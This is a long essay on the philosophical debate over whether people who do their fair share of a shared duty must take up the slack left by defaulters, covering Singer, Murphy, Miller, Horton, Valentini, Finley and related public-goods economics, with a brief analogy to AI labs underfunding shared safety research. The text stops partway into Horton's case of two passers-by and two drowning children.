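# The duty to take up the slack left by those who neglect their fair share

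## Fair shares, partial compliance and slack

When people share a duty, some of them often neglect it. The rest then have to work out whether they must do more than they would have had to if everyone had helped. Philosophers call doing more "taking up the slack", and they have argued for about fifty years over whether anyone has a duty to do it.

In the standard case, ten children are drowning in a pond and ten adults stand on the shore. Each adult could save all ten children, but if they divided the work evenly, each would save one. Nine of the adults walk away, and the question is what the tenth must do.

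*Partial Compliance Theory*, by the political philosophers Kugelberg and Stemplowska, presents the case this way and credits it to Peter Singer, who is best known for arguing that affluent people must give far more to the poor. In Singer's own version, in *The Life You Can Save* (2022), you are one of the ten adults. You carry one child to safety and find that four other adults have each done the same while five have walked on, leaving five children in the water. The five rescuers could save the rest by rescuing one more child each, whereas the lone rescuer in Kugelberg and Stemplowska's version would have to save nine more. Everyone in the debate agrees that she must save one child, but they dispute whether she must save the other nine.

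### Terms

An agent's *fair share* is what they would have to do if everyone who shares the duty did their part. In the pond case, it is saving one child. Under *full compliance*, everyone bound by a duty does their part, and under *partial compliance*, some do not. *Slack* is the part of the shared task left undone because some agents neglect their fair share. A *complier* does at least their fair share, and a *defaulter* culpably does less.

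Fair shares need not be equal. In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (2023), Finley imagines three drowning children and two swimmers, one of whom could save two children as easily as the other could save one. Their fair shares are two children and one. Fair shares of money can differ too. Singer estimates that about $130 billion a year would lift almost everyone out of extreme poverty, which is double a figure from *The Economist* that he thinks is too low. Split equally among the world's roughly one billion affluent people, that is $130 each. But some of them earn barely more than the average income in Portugal and others are billionaires, so he prefers a sliding scale, on which the rich give a larger percentage of their income. A fair share therefore depends on the size of the task and on a rule for dividing it. People can disagree about both and still agree that someone who gave nothing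 fell short.

The definition of a defaulter requires culpability. If a falling tree blocks nine of the adults from reaching the shore, the tenth is again alone with ten drowning children, but nobody has defaulted. Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out that writers sometimes use "noncompliance" for any shortfall, even an innocent one, and sometimes only for wrongdoing. The narrower sense is more useful here because the two sides disagree about whether the others' choice to leave affects the tenth adult's duty.

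The debate also leaves out cases in which the remaining compliers can do nothing useful. If it took all ten adults to save even one child and nine left, there would be no point asking whether the tenth must do more. Kugelberg and Stemplowska consider only cases in which the remaining compliers can still change the outcome.

In *Taking up the slack?* (2013), the Oxford political theorist Miller describes cases in which many agents can avert some harm by acting together and can divide the responsibility fairly, so that each knows what to do. Some then comply, while others shirk although they could have complied. The agents can be countries as well as individual people. Miller's examples include rescues, donations to aid agencies, national quotas for catching ocean fish and national targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

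Finley uses a real example from the Mediterranean. In 2013 a boat carrying about five hundred migrants from Libya caught fire and sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa, and more than three hundred of them died. Italy then launched Mare Nostrum, a naval search and rescue programme that reportedly saved some two hundred thousand people in the year it ran. The programme was expensive, and Italy appealed to the rest of the European Union for help. The EU's border agency, Frontex, then replaced it with Operation Triton, which critics faulted for putting border control ahead of rescue. Italy complained that it should not have to carry out all the rescues alone, and Finley reads the other states' response as apparent agreement. The complaint made sense even though nobody had worked out each state's exact share, because Italy's share was less than the whole.

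### Ideal and nonideal theory

The language of compliance comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002). In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls distinguishes ideal theory, or strict compliance theory, from partial compliance theory. Ideal theory works out the principles that would govern a society in which everyone acts justly and does their part. Partial compliance theory, which later writers usually call nonideal theory, works out how to deal with injustice, including questions of punishment, just war, civil disobedience and compensation. Rawls grants that these problems are the urgent ones, the ones people meet in everyday life, but he starts with ideal theory because he believes that nothing else gives a systematic grasp of them. May (2021), in *Why Strict Compliance?*, identifies two features of Rawls's ideal theory, the assumption that everyone complies and its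 priority over nonideal theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* adds the assumption that conditions are reasonably favourable, so that hunger, for instance, does not overwhelm people's capacity for moral reasoning. As Kugelberg and Stemplowska stress, Rawls also asks under what conditions people, being as they are, could sustain full compliance.

Rawls was writing about the main institutions of a society, which are a much larger matter than a rescue at a pond, but the distinction still shows what is odd about the tenth adult's position. Her fair share is a result from ideal theory, because it is calculated on the assumption that all ten adults wade in. The other nine have left, and it is not obvious that a share calculated on that assumption still settles her duty.

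Economists warn about such inferences with the theorem of the second best, which Kugelberg and Stemplowska illustrate with a medical example from the philosopher David Estlund. Pill A cures a patient's pain but causes nausea worse than the pain, and pill B removes the nausea, so the best course is to take both. If pill B runs out, it does not follow that the patient should keep taking pill A just because it was part of the best course. Similarly, saving one child was the tenth adult's part in the best plan for ten rescuers, but the claim that she need save only one requires its own argument once she is the only rescuer. The claim that she must save all ten also needs an argument, since the theorem does not establish it.

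The comparison with full compliance remains useful. Kugelberg and Stemplowska note that it gives a benchmark for how much is lost through noncompliance, and that the victims of noncompliance may have claims to compensation that they would otherwise lack. In the pond case, we know from this comparison that nine of the ten rescues were other people's responsibility.

### The two views and their history

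On the *fair-share view*, a complier never has a duty to do more than her fair share. The tenth adult must save one child and may then go home. Some proponents soften this view. Kugelberg and Stemplowska report that Miller, for example, denies that justice requires anything more in such cases but accepts that a humanitarian obligation to step in may remain.

On the *slack-taking view*, compliers must do some or all of what defaulters leave undone, at least when the need is grave, so the tenth adult must go back into the water. Supporters of this view disagree about when she may stop. Finley defends a duty to take up at least some slack but leaves the amount open.

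The debate began with Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He wrote it in November 1971 about East Bengal, now Bangladesh, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had produced at least nine million refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. Singer considered the objection that if everyone in his circumstances gave £5, there would be enough, so he had no obligation to give more than £5. He rejected this conclusion because the others were not giving £5. The essay's pond example has one drowning child and some onlookers who do nothing. The version with ten children came in his later work.

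L. Jonathan Cohen took the other side in his 1981 article *Who Is Starving Whom?* Liam Murphy gave the fair-share view its fullest defence, first in a 1993 article and then in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He argued against utilitarianism, which requires everyone to do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Critics had long complained that it demands too much. In the book, Murphy dismissed that complaint as little more than an endorsement of the status quo, and objected instead that utilitarianism is unfair to people who comply with it while others do not. Under his alternative, each person must promote the good, but need not sacrifice more than they would if everyone complied. Murphy called this the cooperative principle in the article and the collective principle in the book. Miller's chapter followed in 2011, and he reprinted it in a 2013 collection of his essays.

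By then, philosophers also disagreed about how to classify the fairness complaint. Murphy denied that a principle is unfair in the ordinary sense if it makes the same demand of everyone, whether or not they comply. In *Fairness and Fair Shares* (2011), Horton replied that one can treat everybody unfairly at once, and remarked that philosophers had made surprisingly little progress on this part of moral theory and had not even agreed on what kind of objection the fairness complaint was.

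Replies to Murphy and Miller soon followed. Anja Karnein argued in 2014 that the unfairness is real but does not cancel the duty to the person in need, and Zofia Stemplowska defended a duty to take up the slack in 2016, limiting her case to people in dire need. In a 2023 article, Finley agrees with Cohen, Murphy and Miller that the extra work is unfair to the complier. They trace the unfairness to the moral principle that demands the work, while he traces it to the people who left it for someone else, whom he calls burden dumpers. On his account, when the nine adults walk away, they wrong the children, and they also wrong the tenth adult if she does their rescuing for them. The debate now covers what defaulters owe compliers as well as what compliers must do, a subject that Singer's essay hardly touched.

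### An AI lab whose rivals neglect safety

A *lab*, meaning a company that develops the most capable AI models, could be in the same position as the tenth adult. Suppose that several labs build systems that might cause the same kind of large-scale harm, and that they could reduce the danger together if each paid for part of the work. Some of that work is a *shared safety good*, meaning that it benefits more than the lab that pays for it. Examples are published research on controlling AI models and testing tools that any developer can use. If some labs spend too little on such goods, the world has less of them than it would under full compliance, and a lab that has done its part, if there is one, could supply some of the rest by spending more. The people whom the harm would strike had no say in which labs neglected their share, just as the children had no say in which adults left. The comparison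 with the pond is imperfect, though. Nobody has fixed the labs' fair shares. The labs also compete, so a careful lab that spends more may lose ground to the companies that neglected their share, whereas a rescuer does not have to fear this from the adults who walked away. And extra spending by one lab cannot replace every precaution that another has skipped, since testing one lab's model more thoroughly does not make a rival's model safer.

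Someone in the tenth adult's position, or someone judging her afterwards, would start with the facts: what the others left undone, whether they really defaulted, and whether anyone else can still do the work. If there is slack and she can take it up, she has to decide whether her duty stops at her fair share. If it doesn't, she has to decide how much more she must do, because a duty to do more than one's share is not necessarily a duty to do everything. The last question is what the defaulters owe to the people they failed and to whoever did their work, since that depends on how much extra she had to do. The careful lab would face the same questions in the same order, with the added difficulty that its rivals are still in the race while it decides.

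## Finding what was left undone and whether someone else can do it

The tenth adult, standing on the shore, knows that ten children are in the water, nine adults have gone, and she can swim. Compliers in larger cases know much less. Before asking whether she must do more than her fair share, a complier has to find out whether she shared the neglected duty with the people who neglected it, how much of it fell to each of them, and whether extra effort from her would achieve anything.

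### Whether the duty was shared

Some duties leave no slack when people neglect them. Murphy treats responsibility for other people's well-being as collective, unlike the duty not to harm, as Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain. Everyone must refrain from wrongfully harming a person, so this duty binds each individual. The duty to rescue applies only to those in a position to help, and it binds them as a group, which then has to divide the work.

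Suppose a hundred people live along a river and one of them poisons it. The other ninety-nine have fully met their own duty not to poison it, and they cannot make up for his act by restraining themselves further. But if the poisoning leaves people downstream without clean water, everyone who can supply some, including the poisoner, has a duty to help. This shared duty is different from the one he broke, which was his alone.

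A rough test is to imagine that the defaulter had never been there. If the nine adults had never come to the pond, the tenth would still have had a duty to rescue children. If nobody had borrowed $500 from Mary, nobody would have a duty to pay her $500. *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence* (Schroeder 2013) uses the example of Mary's loan to distinguish exact duties from duties such as charity, which leave people some latitude. A borrower cannot repay more than she owes, because the surplus would be a gift, whereas people can give more to charity than duty requires. This makes sense if the duty of beneficence belongs to a group, because a person who gives more than her share is usually doing part of someone else's.

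According to Schroeder, Murphy treats beneficence as a group's duty because it is agent-neutral. It gives everyone the same aim, that people's lives should go well, whereas a loan gives the borrower an aim that nobody else has. A duty of this kind raises two problems that a borrower never faces, which are how the members should divide the responsibility and what happens to a member who complies when another shirks. Murphy answers the second with the compliance condition, under which a principle of beneficence may not demand more of an agent because others comply less.

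Igneski argues in *Collective Duties of Beneficence* that ten strangers on a shore can hold a duty together, even though they have no leader and no way of making decisions. On this account, if there is evidence that a number of people together can prevent a harm, and they know this or should know it, the group has a duty to prevent it, and that duty explains why each member has one. Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, accepts for the sake of argument that the duty starts with the group, but argues that the tenth adult is also an individual facing a drowning child and may have duties as one. Murphy told Enoch in correspondence that no duties apply to people as individuals in cases of beneficence, which Enoch finds highly implausible. If Murphy is right, a complier who knows her share of the group's duty knows all that she owes, whereas on Enoch's view she may owe more.

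When people share a duty and some neglect their part, the others may not have to do it for them. The teachers in a university department share a duty to mark their students' exams, and parents may share a duty to tidy a primary school's hall after an event. Stemplowska doubts that those who have done their part in such cases must finish the rest, though she gives no argument for this. She defends a duty to take up the slack only in cases of dire need.

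In *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, Valentini argues that whether people owe it to others to take up the slack depends on their roles. She imagines a university whose contracts give each academic a rigid set of tasks, so that when someone is away, classes do not happen and marks come back late. More flexible contracts would solve the problem. Seventy per cent of the staff campaign for them and could succeed with some extra effort, while the other thirty per cent take no interest. Valentini thinks the students can complain about the university and the thirty per cent, but cannot claim the extra effort as something the seventy per cent owe them. She judges a second university differently because everyone there understands that colleagues cover for one another. If Tom cannot or will not attend a meeting on reforming the marking system, Sam owes it to the students to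 go in his place.

Valentini thinks high stakes make a duty weightier but do not give anyone the standing to demand that a complier do more. When lives are at stake or people are in severe poverty, she thinks compliers may well have a duty to do more, but as a matter of beneficence. She and Stemplowska therefore agree about the gravest cases. They could disagree about minor ones, since an academic who has accepted a job that includes covering for colleagues may have to mark a colleague's exams even though nobody is in dire need. A complier should therefore consider both how badly people need the missing work and what she has agreed to do.

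### How large each share is

An agreement can also determine each person's share. In one of Schroeder's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol play together as a piano trio and rehearse at David's house, and in return the trio agrees to paint it. Alice falls ill, Bob and Carol paint two thirds, and David comes home to an unfinished house. He could naturally say that the three of them owe him a painted house and can settle the rest among themselves. It also isn't obvious that Alice's share was a third. Perhaps the others promised her, to get her to join, that she would carry only a quarter of the group's burdens, or perhaps the trio divides its chores by rolling dice. A group can use whatever rule it has agreed on, however odd. People who happen to be beside the same pond have no such agreement, so they need another basis for dividing the work.

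Comparing people's shares also requires a unit of measurement. Counting tasks is inadequate, as Finley's example of three drowning children and two unequal swimmers shows. Suppose each rescue takes the strong swimmer one unit of effort and the weak swimmer two. If the strong swimmer saves two children and the weak swimmer saves one, each uses two units of effort, so their shares are equal when measured by sacrifice.

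Murphy measures shares by sacrifice. Noggle (2009), in *Give Till It Hurts?*, describes the limit in Murphy's theory as the level of sacrifice that would be best if everyone else also made the best sacrifice. A share measured this way can stay the same while the tasks it requires change. If one donor drops out of a relief effort, for example, another may have to buy food instead of tents without spending any more.

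Measuring slack in sacrifice also shows why taking it up can require more effort from the complier than the defaulter saves by leaving it. If the strong swimmer goes home, he saves himself two units of effort. The weak swimmer would need four more units to rescue the two children he should have saved, and probably more than four because she is getting tired. In Finley's version, she saves one of them with tremendous effort and the other drowns. Finley holds that only the strong swimmer wronged the child who drowned, since the weak swimmer had done all she could. If she had stopped after one rescue, both swimmers would have wronged both remaining children.

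Murphy, according to Schroeder, would divide the work in whatever way does the most good, whereas Cohen would divide it fairly. In the same example, if effort is all that counts and the strong swimmer does not tire, the best plan is for him to save all three children, which takes three units of effort in total instead of four. A fair division would have the weak swimmer do some of the work.

It is also hard to say what counts as a sacrifice. Murphy compares how well an agent's life goes with how well it would go if everyone complied. Schroeder points out, and Murphy accepts, that some people are already worse off than they would be under full compliance, so Murphy's principle requires no help from them. They could refuse even to throw a life preserver to a drowning child. Murphy tries to soften this result, but Schroeder thinks he has little success. We could avoid it by counting only what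 a person gives up in the rescue itself, but that would ignore whatever else the person is already doing for others.

Once people have a unit, they can still choose among several rules for dividing the total. Valentini names capacity, contribution to the problem and benefit from existing injustice as possible criteria, and leaves the choice open. An equal split is simpler than any of these. Suppose three countries must clean up a lake at a cost of $90 million. Country A earns 60 per cent of their combined income, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. C caused 60 per cent of the pollution, B 30 per cent and A 10 per cent. The table shows each country's share under three rules and what it actually pays, in millions of dollars.

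| Country | Equal parts | Ability to pay | Contribution to the problem | Actually pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 54 | 9 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| C | 30 | 9 | 54 | 9 |

The countries pay $66 million between them, so they are $24 million short whichever rule is right. But who left the gap depends on the rule. If the shares are equal, C owes another $21 million and B another $3 million. If they follow income, A owes the whole $24 million. If they follow pollution, C has fallen short by $45 million, and A has already taken up $21 million of that. Country A might say that it has paid its fair share and the rest is someone else's problem, but to justify this it would have to defend equal shares against shares based on income.

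An equal split needs no information about the parties and works well when they are alike, as the ten adults are, but it is a much greater burden for a poor country than for a rich one. Dividing by ability to pay comes closer to equal sacrifice, but a flat percentage of income is still harder on the poor, so Singer prefers a sliding scale. Dividing by contribution to the harm suits the lake but not the pond, where none of the adults pushed the children in. It also changes the kind of duty involved, because a country that wrongfully polluted a lake has its own duty to repair the damage, as the man who poisoned the river does, and the others share only a duty to help if it doesn't.

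Whatever the rule, a complier can misjudge who has defaulted if she looks only at the task she is working on. Finley imagines that Italy is rescuing migrants at sea, Bulgaria is rescuing others on its land border with Turkey, and France is rescuing nobody. Italy complains, and France begins to help Bulgaria. Italy has as much to do as before, but France is now doing its part, because Finley allows states some choice about which rescues to support. To find out who has left slack, Italy has to count what the other states contribute to all the needed rescues.

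### Whether anyone else will act, and whether more effort would help

Once a complier knows that others have fallen short, she still needs to know whether anyone else will do the work. In Enoch's example, a child is drowning in a swimming pool, and a competent swimmer nearby must jump in if this poses no serious risk to her. If a lifeguard is on duty, perhaps she need not, but she must if she knows that he will stay in his chair. Enoch adds that whether the lifeguard is violating a duty makes no difference to the child's claim on her. Proponents of the fair-share view deny this when people share a duty of beneficence, but they too would need to know what the lifeguard will do.

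Finley separates two meanings of "expect". He holds that a rescuer must save as many people as she can, given her abilities, the size of the need, the burden she can reasonably bear and the part of the need that she can expect others to meet. We can expect the nine adults to save nine children in the sense that they ought to, but we can also expect them to save none, because they are walking away. If the tenth adult relied only on what they ought to do, she would leave nine children to drown. If the nine relied only on what she is likely to do, they could excuse themselves whenever someone conscientious was nearby. Finley therefore uses both senses. The others' unwillingness increases the need she faces, but it does not reduce the share for which each of them is responsible.

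Sometimes nobody can make up for a defaulter. Finley describes a poisoned man who will die without an antidote made of two ingredients, neither of which works alone. Jones has one and Smith has the other. Jones brings hers and pleads with Smith, but he refuses to part with his because he likes its colour, and the man dies. Finley holds Smith responsible for the death, but not Jones. In a second version, neither is willing to help, and Finley blames both, although neither could have saved the man alone. The two versions differ in Jones's willingness to help. People's reasons to change an outcome disappear when they cannot change it, but their reasons to be willing to help remain. Jones could not have taken up Smith's slack, but she had to offer her ingredient and try to persuade him.

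Economists have a more general way of describing when one contributor can make up for another. Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which individual contributions combine into a good that everyone enjoys. The amount available is the sum of the contributions for a *total-effort* good, the largest single contribution for a *best-effort* good (he called it "best-shot"), and the smallest for a *weakest-link* good.

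Suppose three people should each contribute four units, but one contributes only one. If the good depends on total effort, its amount falls from twelve to nine, and either of the others can restore it by giving three more units. Famine relief works roughly like this, because a pound from one donor buys as much food as a pound from another. If the good depends on the smallest contribution, as a chain's strength depends on its weakest link, its amount falls from four to one and stays there even if another contributor gives a hundred. The antidote is a similar case, since Jones could not have helped by bringing twice as much of her own ingredient. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, an experimental paper on the provision of public goods, distinguishes goods for which contributions are substitutes from goods for which they are complements, and gives the weakest-link good as a prominent example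 of complements.

If the good depends on the best effort, its amount remains at four, because the other two have each contributed four and only the largest contribution counts. But then asking all three to try equally hard was wasteful. In the search for a cure, for example, it may be enough for one team to find the formula, so a fair plan might give the search to a single team and have the others share its costs. If that team defaults, the whole search is left undone, and any other team with the ability can do all of it. If two teams step in, half their work may be wasted, so it is especially important here to find out what the others are doing.

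These differences also affect how much slack there is likely to be. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, note that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts. They expected the least free-riding on weakest-link goods, where a person who skimps reduces what she gets herself, and the most on best-effort goods, where she can hope that someone else will provide the good. Their experiments, in which players chose one after another, strongly confirmed this prediction. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, compliers will find slack most often where one of them could take it all up, and least often where extra work of their own kind would be useless. Even then, a complier can sometimes pay to strengthen the weak link, help the person responsible for it, or find a replacement, as Jones might have done if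 another chemist had held a supply of Smith's ingredient.

### When doing one's usual part is a mistake

Other people's default can raise the question of whether the complier should add to her fair share, but it can also make the fair share itself the wrong thing to do. Suppose two crews are each building half of a flood wall, which protects the town only to the height of the lower half. Each metre of protection is worth ten units to the town, and each metre a crew builds costs three. If both crews build four metres, the town gains 40 units at a cost of 24. Now suppose the second crew stops at one metre. If the first crew still builds four, the town gains ten units at a cost of fifteen, a net loss of five. If the first crew also stops at one metre, the town gains ten at a cost of six. Even building nothing would be better than building four metres, since the net loss would be only three,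 the cost of the other crew's metre.

The theorem of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956, concerns this sort of situation. Suppose that the value of an outcome depends on what the complier does, *x*, and what the others do, *z*, and that the best combination is *x*\* and *z*\*. If the others will not do *z*\*, the complier's best choice need not be *x*\*. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, stress that the theorem shows only that she cannot assume she should keep to *x*\*, not that she ought to depart from it. They find that several philosophers have read it as the stronger claim. The proof also requires that value change smoothly with *x* and *z*. The flood wall fails that condition, because extra height on one half suddenly stops being useful once that half is taller than the other. Building to four metres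 is therefore a similar mistake to the one the theorem exposes, but the theorem does not strictly cover it.

In practice, it matters whether the contributions interact, as Estlund's two pills do, since one treats the other's side effect. Hammerton and Patra contrast this with a patient who is prescribed a rub for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes. If the pharmacy runs out of drops, the patient should still use the rub, because it helps the ankle whatever happens to the eyes. The value is then a sum, *g*(*x*) + *h*(*z*), and the best *x* is the same whatever *z* turns out to be. The flood wall is more like the pills, while the pond is like the ankle and the eyes. A child whom the tenth adult saves is alive whether or not anyone saves the other children, so the other adults' departure gives the tenth no reason to leave out her own rescue.

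Thresholds raise a similar problem. Hammerton and Patra describe a saver whose adviser recommends paying $1,000 into a retirement fund because the government will match it, but who has only $900. If the government matches every dollar, she should contribute all $900. If it matches only contributions of at least $1,000, she gets no match, and on the adviser's reasoning she should keep her money. Many joint projects also need a minimum amount of support. If others default and a complier's fair share would leave the total just short of the threshold, she might do better to give nothing, or enough extra to reach it, than to give only her share.

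Enoch describes a case in which the right response is to decline. A journal asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper. He ought to accept and write the review on time, but if he accepts he will put it off, which would be worse for the journal and the paper's author than a refusal. His unreliability doesn't excuse him. But if his assistant answers his letters and knows he would put the review off, she ought to decline on his behalf, because acting as though he would do his part would make things worse.

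A complier could easily abuse this reasoning by deciding too quickly that her share is pointless. Valentini allows a person to do nothing when others' default makes contributing pointless. In her example, John, a shop owner in the United Kingdom, would have to delay refurbishing his shop to pay his share of a campaign for fairer social institutions, and he can be virtually certain that too few others will join for it to succeed. Valentini thinks justice does not require him to waste his money. But a reasonable person must be able to foresee the pointlessness with a high degree of certainty, and mere doubt about success does not release him. He should also signal that he is ready to do his share, unless doing so is manifestly pointless. If everyone hides their willingness, each will reasonably believe that the others are unwilling, and a reform that most of them would have supported will fail.

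Valentini argues that John may not simply keep what he has saved either. He is better off than he would have been if he had paid for the campaign, so he can afford to give more to other people in need and ought to do so. Donating more than two hundred pounds to Oxfam might have been a considerable sacrifice if he had borne the costs of the reform, but it isn't one now.

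## The case for stopping at the fair share

A complier who finds slack and could take it up may still have no duty to do so. Murphy, Miller and Cohen all think she may stop at her fair share, but for independent reasons. Murphy holds that other people's default cannot increase what she owes. Miller holds that the neglected work remains the defaulter's responsibility. Cohen worries that more people will default if they know that others have a duty to cover for them.

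### What Murphy's principle requires

Murphy introduced the compliance condition in his 1993 article as a test for principles of beneficence. Such a principle "should not increase its demands on agents" as the compliance we can expect from other people falls (quoted in Mulgan 1994, *The Demands of Consequentialism*). In his 2000 book, Murphy extends the test to every agent-neutral principle and adds a benchmark. Under partial compliance, a principle may not demand more of an agent than it would, in an otherwise unchanged situation, "under full compliance from now on" (quoted in DiGiovanni 2012, *Against Collective Consequentialism*).

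Suppose ending a local famine would cost £10,000, a hundred people could each easily pay £100, and ninety refuse. Under utilitarianism, each of the other ten must pay £1,000, provided that the money would do more good in the famine than in their own lives. That violates the compliance condition, because nobody would have had to pay more than £100 if everyone had complied.

The condition rules out principles but does not specify what anyone must do, so Murphy also proposed the cooperative principle. In Mulgan's slightly reworded version, everyone must do whatever makes the outcome best, as under utilitarianism, unless some people are not complying. In that case an agent may still do whatever makes the outcome best, but she need not sacrifice more than would have been best if everyone had complied. She must choose the action within that limit that does the most good, or do something else just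 as good.

The book's version, the collective principle, is more exact and, in Murphy's words, "horribly cumbersome". Lambeth's *The Structure of the Duty of Beneficence* (2003) sets it out in full. Let *W* be the well-being an agent could expect if she looked after her own interests as well as she could in the world as it is. Let *F* be the well-being she could expect, in the same situation, if everyone complied from now on. The most she must sacrifice is *W* − *F*, or nothing if *F* is at least as large as *W*. If *W* is 100 and *F* is 90, she must give up as much as 10 units wherever they will do the most good. Murphy adds a second clause, that nobody has to impose a loss on another person unless that person would remain at least as well off as under full compliance. Without it, the principle might require a neighbour to take her savings and feed a village with them.

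Under Murphy's principle, full compliance determines only how much a person must sacrifice, not what she does with it. Someone who follows the principle therefore avoids the mistake of the crew that builds four metres of flood wall beside another crew's one metre.

Murphy's collective principle excuses more than a refusal to throw a life preserver. Lambeth imagines a destitute man whose well-being is 10 and would be 50 if everyone complied. Because refraining from a profitable robbery, or even a murder, would be a sacrifice for him, the principle does not require him to refrain until he reaches 50. Murphy answers that beneficence is only part of morality, and he would add a separate ban on imposing losses that the collective principle does not require.

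### The size of the demands and the people who bear them

According to DiGiovanni, Murphy (2000) dismisses the complaint that utilitarianism is too demanding because any moral theory can make extreme demands in the wrong circumstances. An American parent with a chronically ill child and no health insurance may have to take whatever job pays best and spend the wages on medical bills. Someone ordered to cooperate with a murderous regime may have to flee or die. Most people accept these demands, so extreme demands alone cannot discredit a theory. On Murphy's account, utilitarianism differs because its demands in the actual world grow when other people fail to do their part. If every affluent person helped, none of them would have to give up very much.

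Murphy's cooperative principle is therefore not lenient. If only one person can avert a disaster and she will die doing so, she must do it, because she would have had to do it under full compliance. Murphy also considers a rich minority in a very poor country that is cut off from the rest of the world. These people would have to sacrifice a great deal under full compliance, and also under the cooperative principle. He suggests that we would not object to this in the way we object to utilitarianism.

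Mulgan finds the demands of Murphy's principle odd, and odder because they vary so much. If the number of starving people rises fiftyfold, the most each rich person must give rises fiftyfold too. If there are enough rich people, that limit may fall to a dollar, and then nobody has to give a second dollar even while people go on starving. Murphy could reply that this is how sharing works, since each person has less to do when more people share a task. But that is only true if the extra people do some of it. On his principle, a rich person who never gives anything still reduces what a generous one has to give.

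Mulgan also doubts that the limit would be low in the actual world. If everyone complied, donors would keep giving even after nobody was starving, until another gift would hurt them as much as it helped the recipient. That could take them far beyond the $130 each in Singer's equal split.

The benchmark also raises a difficulty about the causes of need. Mulgan compares a famine that nobody caused with one that arises because the owners of the grain refuse to sell it or give it away. Full compliance would not have prevented the first, so outsiders owe their share of the relief, but it would have prevented the second, so on the 1993 principle they owe nothing. Murphy answered a similar objection by treating violence and theft as breaches of separate prohibitions. This helps if soldiers have burned the crops, but not with hoarders, who are merely failing to be generous. The words "from now on"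 in the later version also help only with the burned crops. Those would still need replacing if everyone complied from today, so outsiders must share the cost. Hoarders who complied from today would release their grain, so outsiders still owe little or nothing even while the hoarders refuse.

### Beneficence as a joint undertaking

Murphy's deeper reason for the compliance condition is that he sees beneficence as a group's duty. According to Lambeth, he distinguishes two ways of sharing an aim. I might have the aim as an individual, as others also do, in which case their failure to do their part matters to me in the same way a drought does, because it leaves me more to do. Or we might have the aim together, as people working on one project.

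Murphy thinks the work in a joint project should be divided equally unless there is a good reason not to, and that doing more good always counts as such a reason. Once the work has been divided in a way that would be fair if everyone complied, he sees no reason to change the division when some members ignore it.

One objection is that Murphy applies his own rule unevenly. If doing more good can justify an unequal division, it might also justify asking compliers to go past their limit. Murphy replies that the cases differ. Under full compliance, an unequal division may be the only way to do more good. Under partial compliance there is a better way, because the defaulters can still decide to do their part. If we hand their work to someone else, we treat their refusal as a natural event rather than a choice.

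Lambeth does not think this follows. We treat people as forces of nature when we act as though nothing could change their minds, and a rescuer can cover for a defaulter without doing that. The tenth adult could shout at the other nine while she swims. Berg (2015), in *Studies in Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, makes a similar reply. A student stays up until two in the morning to finish a group project, and a wife does the laundry that her husband refuses to do, and both still hold the others responsible. Murphy's argument also depends on whether there is time for defaulters to reconsider. A country that has missed this year's emissions target may respond to pressure next year, but a drowning child cannot wait.

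Berg and Lambeth both question the joint picture. Berg points out that a duty can require other people's help without being collective, as when we care for ageing parents, and that a person can give money to the poor on her own. Lambeth thinks Murphy has built his conclusion into the description. Partners in a project could agree to treat a colleague's laziness like bad weather, and individuals with separate aims could still care whether a shortfall was somebody's fault. He tests the idea on Bill and Maude, the only two people able to teach the residents of an overpopulated village about birth control. Bill goes home to Canada to watch the Stanley Cup, and their visas will soon expire. On Murphy's view Maude need not do Bill's share, but Lambeth expects many people to think she must.

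Lambeth finds no direct argument in Murphy's book for the joint picture, only the claim that it is plausible and fits the compliance condition. Murphy ends the book by conceding that no single argument in it is likely to persuade, but he hopes that together they make his view more convincing than the alternatives. His case therefore depends heavily on whether his principle gives acceptable answers in particular cases.

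### Whether the demand is unfair

Most people would call it unfair to make the ten donors pay £1,000 each. Murphy resists calling it unfair in the standard, comparative sense because utilitarianism requires everyone to cover for others, including the defaulters who ignore the requirement. He credits this argument to Derek Parfit. In 1993 Murphy concluded that we cannot call such a principle unfair. In the book he allows that the word is "defensible", because his objection is connected with fairness, though not in the standard sense.

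Horton replies with a story about a prisoner, Jake, who agrees to do a month's extra work for extra rations. When the month ends, the warden tells him that he must do a second month first. Jake objects, and the warden says that he can't be acting unfairly, because he treats every prisoner the same. Nobody would accept this defence. The warden has met a formal requirement of fairness, that he treat like cases alike, but broken a material one, that people honour their agreements. Horton argues that utilitarianism breaks a different material requirement, that the burdens of a common task should fall equitably on everyone who ought to contribute and not only on those who do.

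The warden example shows that equal treatment is not enough for fairness. It does not settle the case of the donors, since Jake had an agreement and they had none. Their case depends on Horton's other requirement, which applies only if relieving famine is a common task. So although Horton rejects what Murphy says about the word, his argument needs something like Murphy's picture of a shared task. Their dispute also affects how strict the limit should be, because Horton thinks ordinary unfairness should be weighed against other considerations, whereas Murphy's condition has no exceptions.

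Both compliers and the people who need help have a grievance when others default. The philosophy blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) argues that if compliers should not have to suffer for others' moral failings, neither should those who need help, who would suffer much more. Murphy treats unfairness in what a principle demands as more central than unfairness in its effects. Berg thinks Murphy gives this distinction far too much weight, since some unfairness is inevitable once people default and the choice is who will bear it. Murphy's principle also leaves compliers bearing some of the unfairness. As DiGiovanni observes, someone who gives her fair share while others give nothing still ends up worse off than they do.

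### Jane, John and the second child

The case that has most damaged Murphy's view involves only four people. In Horton's version, two passers-by, Jane and John, come upon two drowning children, and either adult could save either child at little sacrifice. Each must save one, but John refuses. The question is whether Jane must save the second child after saving the first.

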